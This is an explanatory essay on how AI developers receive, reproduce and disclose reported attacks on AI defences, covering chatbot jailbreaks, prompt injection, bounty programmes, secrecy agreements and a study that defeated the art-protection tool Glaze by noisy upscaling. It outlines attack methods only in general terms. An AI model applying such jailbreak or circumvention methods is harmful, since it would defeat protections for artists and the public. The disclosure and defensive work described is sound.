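# How AI developers should respond to published attacks on their defences

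## What it means to attack an AI defence and to disclose the attack

A defence against AI misuse is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI system to cause harm. Some defences are built into a company's own product, while others are tools that outsiders use to protect themselves from products they do not control. Researchers test both kinds by trying to break them, and they often succeed. The developer then has to decide what to check, what to fix and what to tell the people who rely on the defence. Software companies have faced the same decisions for decades and have settled on a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately before publishing it at an agreed time. AI developers have adopted much of this routine, though parts of it fit their systems badly.

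### Two defences and how they fail

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool from the University of Chicago that protects artists from imitation. Someone can copy an illustrator's style by further training a general image-generating model on as few as twenty of the illustrator's pictures. Before posting a picture, the artist can use the tool to add an adversarial perturbation, a small change that is hard for people to see but misleads a model. The change shifts the picture's representation inside the model towards another style. A model that trains on enough of these pictures then produces imitations in the wrong style.

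The other example is a filter on a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot adds a second model, a classifier, which blocks any answer that appears to give, say, instructions for making a weapon. Such a filter is a safeguard, meaning a defence that a developer builds into or around a model to prevent harmful use. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a description of both kinds by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in which classifiers work from outside the model, while training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the model itself.

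An attack is a procedure that makes a defence fail at its task. A successful attack on Glaze lets a forger train a model on protected pictures and produce convincing imitations. The usual attack on a chatbot is a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to answer one harmful question or one kind of question. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it. UKTN reported in *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined, although the level of protection varied between companies.

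An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and security engineers have long held that a defence should withstand it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that an army's cipher system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against countermeasures aimed at it, and reported that its success rate stayed above 85 per cent. But a developer's own test covers only the attacks that the developer thought of. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, later concluded that forgers could easily get around Glaze and two similar tools. They stress that the forger moves second, choosing a method after the artist has committed to a perturbation by posting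 the picture.

### How software security coordinates disclosure

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, people who found holes in software shared their findings by email and in online magazines. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between for finders and software makers since its founding in 1988, according to its *Why We Wrote This Guide*. In October 2000 it adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a patch, with exceptions for unusual cases.

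CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets out the standard sequence for coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). A researcher discovers a vulnerability and reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator where necessary. The vendor confirms that the problem is real, ranks it against other work and prepares a fix, and the reporter confirms that the fix works. The parties then publish, and whoever runs the software installs the fix. Publication comes before installation because far fewer people install a fix when nobody has told them what it is for. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives this reason for the advice by CISA and four partner agencies against "silent fixes", which vendors ship without mentioning the vulnerability.

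The embargo is the agreed period between the private report and publication. Ninety days is a common length, and the best-known version of the rule is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. If a vendor ships a patch within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, it normally publishes anyway. The right length is disputed, and CERT/CC still uses 45 days, but researchers have already applied the ninety-day custom to AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites a team that found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and published only after the ninety days had passed.

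Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two simpler policies, each of which has had serious defenders. One is full secrecy, which keeps the flaw from all outsiders in the hope that attackers will not learn of it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* notes that evidence on how well this works is hard to find because the cases are hidden by definition. Hall and colleagues object that the danger lies in the flaw itself, and that hiding one researcher's attack does not stop someone else from finding another. Secrecy also affects how finders behave. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports that when people who discover vulnerabilities have no responsible way to publish, they often feel they have to go public to pressure the vendor into acting.

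Immediate publication, called full disclosure, lets users protect themselves at once and lets other researchers confirm the finding. It also gives attackers a working method before a fix exists. In a milder variant, researchers publish a warning but withhold the technical details for a while.

The case for an embargo depends on three unstated conditions: the vendor can produce a fix, the reporter knows which vendor to tell, and the fix reaches the people who are exposed. These conditions usually hold for ordinary software, but each of them can fail for AI defences.

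### Where AI defences differ from ordinary software

Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute have broadly welcomed efforts to find safeguard bypasses in the way that companies find software bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes their support for bug bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The NCSC has also identified a limit to the comparison with software bugs. In SQL injection, an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for data, and programmers prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly apart. In prompt injection, the attacker similarly plants instructions in text that a language model will process, but the model has no strict separation between instructions and data. The NCSC therefore warned that developers may never eliminate the problem, according to ADS's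 *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025).

Often there is no faulty line of code to correct. The weakness is a tendency that the model acquired from its training data, and it appears in some fraction of cases. Cattell and colleagues illustrate this with a spam filter. Such a filter is expected to miss some messages, so a developer learns almost nothing from a report of one missed message, and even thousands may call only for new training data. A report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is more significant. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once, and failures of a filter against weapon-making instructions seem to fit that description. The developer therefore has to decide what failure rate counts as a break, which is rarely necessary with an ordinary software bug. Patches for machine-learning systems also often fix only part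 of the weakness and cost money or reduce performance, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed some years ago. CSET also thought at the time that attacks on such systems were too brittle to matter much in practice, but the AI Security Institute's results make that view hard to maintain.

One attack may work on several companies' models. In an extreme case, CERT/CC issued a notice about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier err. The weakness affected every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, and no single vendor owned the method or could fix it. More often, the affected companies can be identified but do not talk to one another. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the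 competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw. The person who found the flaw has to notify each company separately, through forms that require different information. The paper proposes a single form that can send one report to many recipients. It calls a flaw "universal" if it affects many systems, whereas a universal jailbreak is one that works across many requests, possibly on only one model. An embargo agreed with one developer does not help the others prepare, and their users lose the protection of secrecy when the researcher publishes.

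The last difference is that some protected material cannot be recalled. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can strengthen the filter for every user overnight. A Glaze user cannot update a picture that somebody has already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues told the makers of the affected tools before publishing, and Glaze's makers released a new version that resisted the specific attacks in the paper, but it could not protect copies that forgers already had. A flaw is patchable if repairing it also protects people who already rely on the defence. This flaw was not patchable for pictures already in circulation, and during an embargo on such a flaw, artists keep posting work that they wrongly believe is safe.

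Central control can leave an outside researcher unable to show that a flaw ever existed. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model usually cannot see which version they are using, and that once the company repairs a flaw, nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

### From vulnerabilities to flaws

Software security terms were not designed for such cases. The standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers weaknesses that, when exploited, harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that explains how to prepare a poison leaks no private files, corrupts no data and keeps running, so this failure falls outside that definition. Cattell and colleagues propose the term "flaws" instead, and a process of coordinated flaw disclosure.

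In this scheme, a flaw is unexpected behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The developer makes this testable by publishing an extended model card, which states what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible, and lists the known problems that the developer does not plan to fix or cannot fix within the next year. A report consists of sample inputs and the outputs that the model should not have given. The developer first checks whether the samples support the report, then whether the behaviour violates the card. It may reject the report as out of scope or as statistically unsound, for instance because the reporter picked an unrepresentative sample. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the developer's confidential data without passing it on. Once the developer accepts a report, the disclosure system keeps the samples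 and reruns them periodically, because a problem that disappears in one version of a model can return in a later one.

Under this definition, the same behaviour can be a flaw in one product and not in another. Prompt injection is out of scope for a developer who releases a bare language model and states that it has no protections, but not for a company that advertises a filtered chatbot. The definition suits defences rather well, because a defence comes with a claim about what it stops. Glaze's makers claimed that it resists adaptive countermeasures, so a successful adaptive attack counts against the tool by their own standard.

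The developer writes the card, however, and can write it narrowly. Cattell and colleagues address this weakness partly with the panel and partly with a clause that brings widespread uses of a general-purpose model into scope even if the developer never planned for them. Longpre and colleagues, who include one of the three people who wrote the earlier proposal, define a flaw more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Because the policy can be implicit, the developer does not have the last word on what counts as a flaw. These definitions matter in practice because vendors frequently exclude jailbreaks from the problems they agree to consider, as Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*.

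### The developer's tasks and who depends on them

The developer of a broken defence has six tasks, roughly in this order: receiving the report, reproducing the attack, grading its severity, repairing the defence, agreeing on when to publish, and speaking publicly. In practice the tasks overlap. For example, talks about timing usually start well before the repair is ready.

Researchers depend most on the first two. Someone who cannot find the right address, or who fears a lawsuit, may keep quiet or may post the attack on social media, where many jailbreaks already end up, according to Longpre and colleagues. Reproduction means running the reported attack again to see whether it gives the reported result. If it does not, the report may be wrong or the developer may have run something slightly different, and the developer usually needs the researcher's help to find out which. Reproduction also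 matters to users, because a developer who wrongly dismisses a report leaves them exposed.

A developer grades an attack to decide how quickly to act and how much other work to put aside. Mistakes in grading can harm people who have no dealings with the developer. An illustrator who loses commissions to a forger chose to use Glaze, but the victim of a weapon built with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot. The repair matters most to existing users, who need to know whether it protects them or only future users. Other developers have the most to lose from a badly chosen publication date, because the attack may also work on their models and they may not hear of it until it is published.

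The public statement reaches artists, engineers elsewhere and the general public at the same time. Artists use it to decide whether to keep posting their work, and engineers use it to learn which designs to avoid. Members of the public have little other information to rely on, since few of them could run the attack themselves.

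## Receiving reports: channels, secrecy agreements and protection for researchers

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. SpaceXAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models and referred people to a safety email address, so Barton-Cooper used that. The email contained screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), the only reply was automatic. Barton-Cooper had no way to find out whether anyone had read the report or repaired the safeguard, and so could not judge when it would be safe to publish anything about the attack.

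### What a working intake needs

Ordinary software companies worked out long ago how to receive vulnerability reports well, and most of the measures cost little. The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a guide for organisations of all sizes, starts with a public address for reports, either a dedicated mailbox or, preferably, a secure web form that also accepts anonymous reports. Because finders often struggle to work out whom to contact, the NCSC also recommends a security.txt file. This short text file sits at a standard place on a website and gives the contact address, a link to the disclosure policy and an expiry date. Anthropic has one, which links to a form on HackerOne, a company that hosts bug bounties for others.

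The policy behind the address has to cover jailbreaks. A researcher who has found one and follows the link in Anthropic's file reaches the company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which dates from February 2025 and covers faults in its websites and computer systems. Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models from this policy but asks for jailbreak reports at a separate email address. The May 2026 version of its public bug bounty page also excludes jailbreaks and gives a different email address, so a newcomer has to guess which one to use. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promises about ordinary vulnerability reports, such as acknowledgement within three business days, apply to jailbreaks reported by email.

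A developer can avoid this confusion by naming safeguard failures in the policy and giving one address for reporting them. Stating which failures are too minor to report also helps. When it launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, OpenAI (2026) told researchers that it did not want reports of jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information easily found with a search engine.

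The NCSC advises organisations to reply promptly to a report, thank the finder and pass the report to whoever is responsible for the affected product. Under its model policy, the organisation promises to reply within five working days and aims to make an initial assessment within ten. The organisation need not commit to a date for the fix, but it should update the finder if the work takes time and tell them when the fix is ready.

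Finding the responsible person can be harder in an AI company, where the people who read the security mailbox may have nothing to do with training the classifier. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, had to approach personal contacts on the right teams to draw attention to their findings. Most researchers have no such contacts, so one named person or role should be responsible for each safeguard report until it is closed, and be able to reach the team that can change the defence.

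Tracking each report makes it clear who is responsible for it. The NCSC suggests giving every report a unique reference number and a status that changes as the work proceeds. When the organisation closes a report, it should record whether the report was out of scope, duplicated an earlier one, led to a repair, or was useful but described something the organisation will not repair. An AI developer is likely to put many reports in the last category, because it may sensibly decide not to fix every narrow jailbreak. Finders can dispute such a decision only if the developer tells them about it.

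Even a university team that maintains a tool such as Glaze could do all of this with a shared mailbox, a one-page policy and a spreadsheet, as long as someone still answers the mail after the students who built the tool graduate.

### What AI vendors accept

Many AI vendors have no public channel for reporting flaws. For the newest version of *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) surveyed 264 companies drawn from the market research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched security.txt files, bug bounty platforms and the web for each company's disclosure policy, and found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36 per cent. Another 40 per cent ran bug bounties, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies published little more than a contact address.

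Only 48 of the companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. For these, the researchers counted how often a policy explicitly included or excluded each type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
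| Data poisoning (planting harmful training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Vendors accept a report when the flaw does damage that security teams already recognise, such as leaking a customer's files or the company's own intellectual property. They are much less willing to accept one when the model merely produces something it should have refused. Yet Piao and colleagues found that content problems such as toxicity, discrimination and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of publicly reported AI incidents involving the vendors they studied. Press coverage probably raises that share, because journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a stolen model.

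Eight vendors attributed their exclusions to a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the reported behaviour as normal for a model. Five, including Meta, cited poor reproducibility, and two, including OpenAI, thought such problems impossible to patch directly. If an attack works only occasionally, the developer can reject that report without refusing all reports of its kind. The difficulty of patching is a better argument against paying for every jailbreak than against accepting reports of them, since a developer can still use the examples to strengthen a filter or watch for similar attempts.

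The survey measures published policies, which may differ from what vendors do. In the largest group, 115 companies have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to address AI, though some of them accept AI reports anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy does not mention such flaws. Companies that provide models do better than average, with only 8 per cent lacking any reporting mechanism. The survey's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before several of the largest developers revised their programmes.

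### What to have in place before inviting attacks

In September 2025, Britain's NCSC and AI Security Institute (AISI) published joint advice on programmes that pay for reports of safeguard bypasses and programmes that accept reports without paying. The post, which appears on AISI's site as *From bugs to bypasses*, draws on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a public competition in which people attacked AI agents.

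The agencies' main condition is that a developer already has mature routines for managing security and handling disclosure. Without them, it might mishandle the reports, as Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. The agencies also want the developer to review its own safeguards and deal with any weaknesses it finds before opening the programme. Otherwise its first hundred reports may describe problems that its own staff could have found in a week, and a serious report may sit unread among them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agencies warn that sorting and managing reports can take considerable effort.

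The agencies recommend a clearly defined scope for the programme, so that participants know what counts as success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, required participants to find one prompt that, from a fresh chat, got the model to answer all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. The agencies also recommend making reports easy to track and reproduce, through measures such as giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools to copy and share the attack. This matters more for a chatbot than for a website, because a small change in wording can decide whether a jailbreak works.

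Some of these choices are hard to make under pressure. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, advises programmes to decide, before reports arrive, whether universal jailbreaks are in scope, who will assess them, and how long an embargo should last when a flaw affects every customer who uses the model through its programming interface.

The British agencies caution that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They also leave several questions to further research, including what incentives participants need and how public a programme should be. Developers' programmes vary widely in how public they are.

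### How the largest developers receive jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer invited researchers bounties for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its time-limited contest into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* tests its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against such requests. Anthropic also has an open form for reporting biological jailbreaks, described in its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. In July 2026, it announced a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks, which unlock help with hacking. Google excluded jailbreaks from the AI bounty it launched in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

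| Channel and date of terms | Who can report | What the developer wants | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological bounty, July 2026 | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biological challenge | $50,000 | Secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic, biological bounty, May 2026 | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that give detailed answers to set biological questions | $35,000 | Secrecy agreement, which also covers repaired flaws |
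| Anthropic, biological form, January 2026 | Anyone | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | None stated | None stated |
| Anthropic, cyber programme, July 2026 | Anyone | Possible cyber jailbreaks of the model Claude Fable 5 | None | No agreement, but Anthropic coordinates timing |
| Google, AI bounty, October 2025 | Anyone | Security and abuse flaws, excluding jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | Not applicable |

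An invited programme has practical advantages. Anthropic restricted entry to an earlier round in 2025 so that it could give participants timely feedback (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Unlike an outsider who finds a flaw by accident, participants in the current programme get free access to a version of the model with the live classifiers, permission to attack it, and advance notice of the questions a successful jailbreak has to answer.

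OpenAI keeps jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty and handles them through private campaigns. It makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and that it could repair with discrete steps. A universal jailbreak could easily cause such harm and still not qualify, because discrete steps might not repair it.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. The first is that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who attempts it, which makes its impact on other users hard to assess. The second is that Google pays whoever reports a flaw first, and it found no good rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. The first reason seems weak for the gravest cases, such as a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session. Duplicates are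 a real problem, but only when reports are paid, so Google could avoid it by running an unpaid channel, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks.

Google encourages people to report jailbreaks through its products instead, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the two reporting tools. One lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but they receive no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. The other is a form for unlawful content and carries a warning that Google may take no action. Both tools collect bad answers, but neither has a place to describe the method that produced them, which a developer would need to repair the safeguard.

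In the same article, the two researchers argue that anyone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's open form is a partial exception. In May 2025 Anthropic began accepting reports of biological jailbreaks found on social media and other public platforms, and by January 2026 the form invited anyone to submit universal jailbreaks they had identified themselves. But the form covers only biological threats, and on its short page about the form Anthropic does not state how quickly it will respond or whether the reporter may later publish.

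The cyber programme is much clearer on that last point. Researchers can submit without signing anything, may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may send the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic created the programme after the US government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 for part of June. The subject matter may be another reason. Anthropic argues that openness about software vulnerabilities generally helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Publishing a way to obtain instructions for a biological weapon has no comparable benefit. That difference would justify keeping the instructions secret, but Anthropic's agreement for its biological bounty covers far more than the instructions.

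### The dispute over secrecy agreements

Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty may tell others that the programme exists and that they are in it. They may not reveal any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed, without the company's express consent. They must also keep information about the test questions, classifiers, models and other participants confidential. OpenAI placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications from its GPT-5.5 bounty under a similar secrecy agreement.

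The companies give little justification for these terms on the programmes' own pages. Anthropic writes only that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality. There is still a good case for some secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the usual reason, that attackers could use a jailbreak published before the developer fixes the flaw. With biological threats, the model's answers are dangerous too. A better filter cannot withdraw an answer that somebody has already posted, so an embargo that simply expired after ninety days would not be enough for that material. There is a similar case for keeping the test questions and classifiers secret, since an attacker could use both to prepare.

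Critics object that the agreements go well beyond this. Once a developer has fixed a jailbreak, a general account of how it worked and how long the fix took would be of little use to an attacker targeting that model, but it would help governments and the public a good deal in judging how well the safeguards hold up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect individual companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Their suspicion is more plausible because the same companies decide how serious each report is.

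If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the terms also do not clearly allow the finder to warn anyone except the company that runs the bounty. In its disclosure policy for ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic encourages researchers to report a shared flaw to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. A company whose model will help somebody make a pathogen seems to deserve a warning at least as much as one that exposes customer data.

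Broad agreements may also discourage the people developers most want to hear from. The NCSC advises organisations not to force finders to sign secrecy agreements, because the finder is only trying to get the flaw fixed. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps without payment. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions, and one user with relevant interests was reluctant to sign. Some jailbreakers respond by posting their methods on social media, which the agreements are supposed to prevent.

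The evidence for this deterrent effect is thin. It consists mostly of forum comments and the experience of a few researchers, and nobody has counted the reports that developers never received. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have a stake because they find jailbreaks and would like to publish about them. However, their account of the terms is accurate, and anyone can check it against Anthropic's page.

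They propose a narrower agreement that would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and send the jailbreak to other companies whose models it affects. In May 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, made a similar demand about software vulnerabilities that companies find with Anthropic's Mythos model. He argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026).

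The narrower agreement addresses most of the developers' arguments and removes the worst effects of the present terms. Deciding how general a description has to be would still be difficult in practice, because a skilled attacker may be able to rebuild a jailbreak from a sentence or two about the idea behind it, especially if other companies have not yet repaired their models. The researcher would have a right to publish something, but would still have to agree on the wording with the developer.

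### Legal protection for people who test safeguards

Testing a safeguard usually means asking a model for things that the developer's terms of use forbid. A researcher who does this without permission risks losing their account and perhaps being sued. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18 per cent of those that do not.

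The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a clause usually protects only research that follows the policy, and many policies exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic, for example, promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic also invites reports of jailbreaks on the same page, so it seems unlikely to sue somebody who sends one, though a cautious university lawyer might still advise a student not to rely on that. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and its promise covers legal action but not closure of the researcher's account.

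Rules from ordinary security research can also conflict with the need for evidence in a jailbreak report. Anthropic asks researchers not to exploit a vulnerability further than necessary to prove it exists. One unauthorised login is enough to prove that a login page is faulty, but a researcher has to obtain many harmful answers to show that a jailbreak is universal. The more convincing this evidence is, the more it looks like a serious breach of the terms of use. The invited bounties solve this by supplying the questions and authorising the tests. An open channel could do something similar by stating how many examples the developer needs, whether harmless substitute questions are acceptable, and how the researcher should store or delete the answers.

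A useful safe harbour for research on AI defences would explicitly name the testing of safeguards and protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. It should also protect a researcher whose report turns out to be wrong, since nobody can be sure of a result before the developer has tried to reproduce it. In return, the developer can reasonably require researchers to report promptly, keep the model's dangerous answers private and make no threats.

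Developers also have legal worries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting the risks of its models because a plaintiff could use the record to show negligence. On this view, it is safer for the company to leave a report unanswered than to acknowledge it. This might explain some of the silence that researchers meet, but there is no direct evidence that it explains any particular case, and a shortage of staff would look the same from outside. Ignoring a report is a poor way to manage the risk anyway, because the researcher still has a dated copy of the email.

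### Attacks that affect several developers

Even a well-run process for receiving reports serves only one company, but the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Many products also run on another company's model, so a researcher who breaks a shop's chatbot may have found a weakness that the shop cannot repair. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in this position either forward such reports to the model's provider or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws.

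Developers accepted long ago that they should warn one another. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic called for a process for developers to disclose significant risks and remedies to each other, modelled on coordinated disclosure in software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among member firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Until they publish this, outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others, or how quickly. The agreement also depends on the finder having reported the jailbreak to a member.

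FLARE-AI, the single reporting form that Longpre and colleagues developed, gives the finder a more direct route. Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other American universities released it as an open-source tool in July 2026. It sends reports into CERT/CC's coordination process, through which CERT/CC can contact all the affected companies, help them arrange repairs and publish an advisory afterwards. No single company controls the process, so none can suppress the finding indefinitely. However, FLARE-AI is still at an early stage, and AI developers are not obliged to respond to its reports.

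Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose a clearinghouse specifically for attacks on AI models. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade each submission by a common standard with the help of outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would then have a limited embargo period to make repairs, and could share examples for training their classifiers. Afterwards the clearinghouse would pay the finder a reward from a fund supported by the developers, help them publish, and release figures on how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take.

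This would remove much of the burden on the finder. But the clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for thieves. The proposal includes secure hosting for shared data, but the organisation would need security at least as good as that of the developers it served. To succeed, it would also need those developers to fund it, take its grades seriously and release researchers from agreements that forbid them to submit the same jailbreak elsewhere.

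A developer can do some of this without waiting for a new institution. It can tell finders from the start that they may warn other companies, as Anthropic does in its cyber programme. When a report arrives, it can ask whether the finder has tried the attack on other models, agree whether it or the finder will contact the affected companies, and record the contact in its tracking system once that is done.

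## Checking a reported attack against the original method

Once a report has reached the person responsible for the defence, the developer has to find out whether the attack works. The first run should copy the researchers' procedure as closely as possible, even where the developer thinks it is unrealistic or could be improved. A rough copy is enough to prove the attack works if it breaks the defence, but if it fails, the reason may be that it is weaker than the original attack.

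Developers are also likely to stop too early when they try to reproduce an attack. If an engineer's copy of the attack fails, the employer has the result it hoped for and the engineer has little reason to look for a bug, whereas researchers who want an attack to work will keep adjusting it until it does. The makers of Glaze faced this problem in 2024, and both sides published enough for readers to follow most of the exchange.

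### What has to match

The developer needs to match the original test in six respects, which look somewhat different for an image tool and for a chatbot.

| What has to match | For a tool like Glaze | For a chatbot's safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code | The researchers' scripts for treating the pictures and training the forger's model | The exact prompts, and any program that writes or varies them |
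| Model | The image generator that the forger trains, including its version | The version of the chatbot that gave the harmful answers |
| Settings | Length and speed of training, and how the model generates pictures | The developer's standing instructions to the model, its randomness setting and the number of attempts |
| Version of the defence | The release that protected the pictures, and the strength the user chose | The filters that were running on the day of the test |
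| Test material | The same artists, pictures and prompts | The same harmful questions |
| Measure of success | The same question, put to the same kind of judge | The same rules for deciding that an answer is harmful |

Developers can easily overlook the number of attempts. Suppose a jailbreak works once in ten tries. A developer who tries it five times has about a 59 per cent chance of seeing only failures (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and may close a correct report as false. With thirty tries, the chance of missing it falls to about 4 per cent.

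The developer of a hosted chatbot should preserve the version the researcher attacked, including its filters, as soon as the report arrives and before anyone starts repairing it.

### How the 2024 study measured Glaze's protection

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They assumed a forger who has access only to protected pictures, and tried four ways of weakening the protection. The most successful, which they call noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then runs it through a model that enlarges images and fills in detail. Glaze's makers had already tested a similar attack, which compresses the picture instead of adding noise, and had reported that the tool withstood it. Changing one preparatory step turned a failed attack into a successful one, so a developer who gets a small detail wrong when reproducing an attack could just as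 easily make a successful one fail.

The study covered five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, the researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and used it to generate images from ten prompts, such as "a golden apple". They gave the same prompts to a model trained on the artist's unprotected pictures. Five annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then compared the two results for each prompt. In one round they chose the image with the higher quality, and in another they chose the one that fitted the artist's style better.

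For one artist, one tool and one method of attack, the success rate is:

success rate = (judgements that prefer the forgery made from protected art) ÷ (10 prompts × 5 annotators)

If annotators preferred the forgery made with the protection to the one made without it in 20 of the 50 judgements, the success rate is 40 per cent. A rate of 50 per cent means they had no overall preference, so the protection made no difference. A rate near zero means the protection almost always spoiled the forgery.

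Annotators who click at random also produce a rate of about 50 per cent, so careless judging makes a defence look broken on this measure. The researchers had this problem in a pilot, where answers were barely better than random, and added quality controls before the main study. Random clicking cannot explain the main results, because some rates were far below 50 per cent. For instance, annotators preferred the quality of the resulting image only 9 per cent of the time when the forger made no effort to get around Mist.

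### What the study found

Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40 per cent for each of the three tools. The averages for Glaze show how it compared with some of the alternatives:

| Method used on pictures protected by Glaze | Quality | Style |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt at circumvention | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| IMPRESS++, an extended version of an earlier attack | 35.4% | 27.8% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% |
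| Best of the four methods for each prompt | 56.6% | 51.2% |

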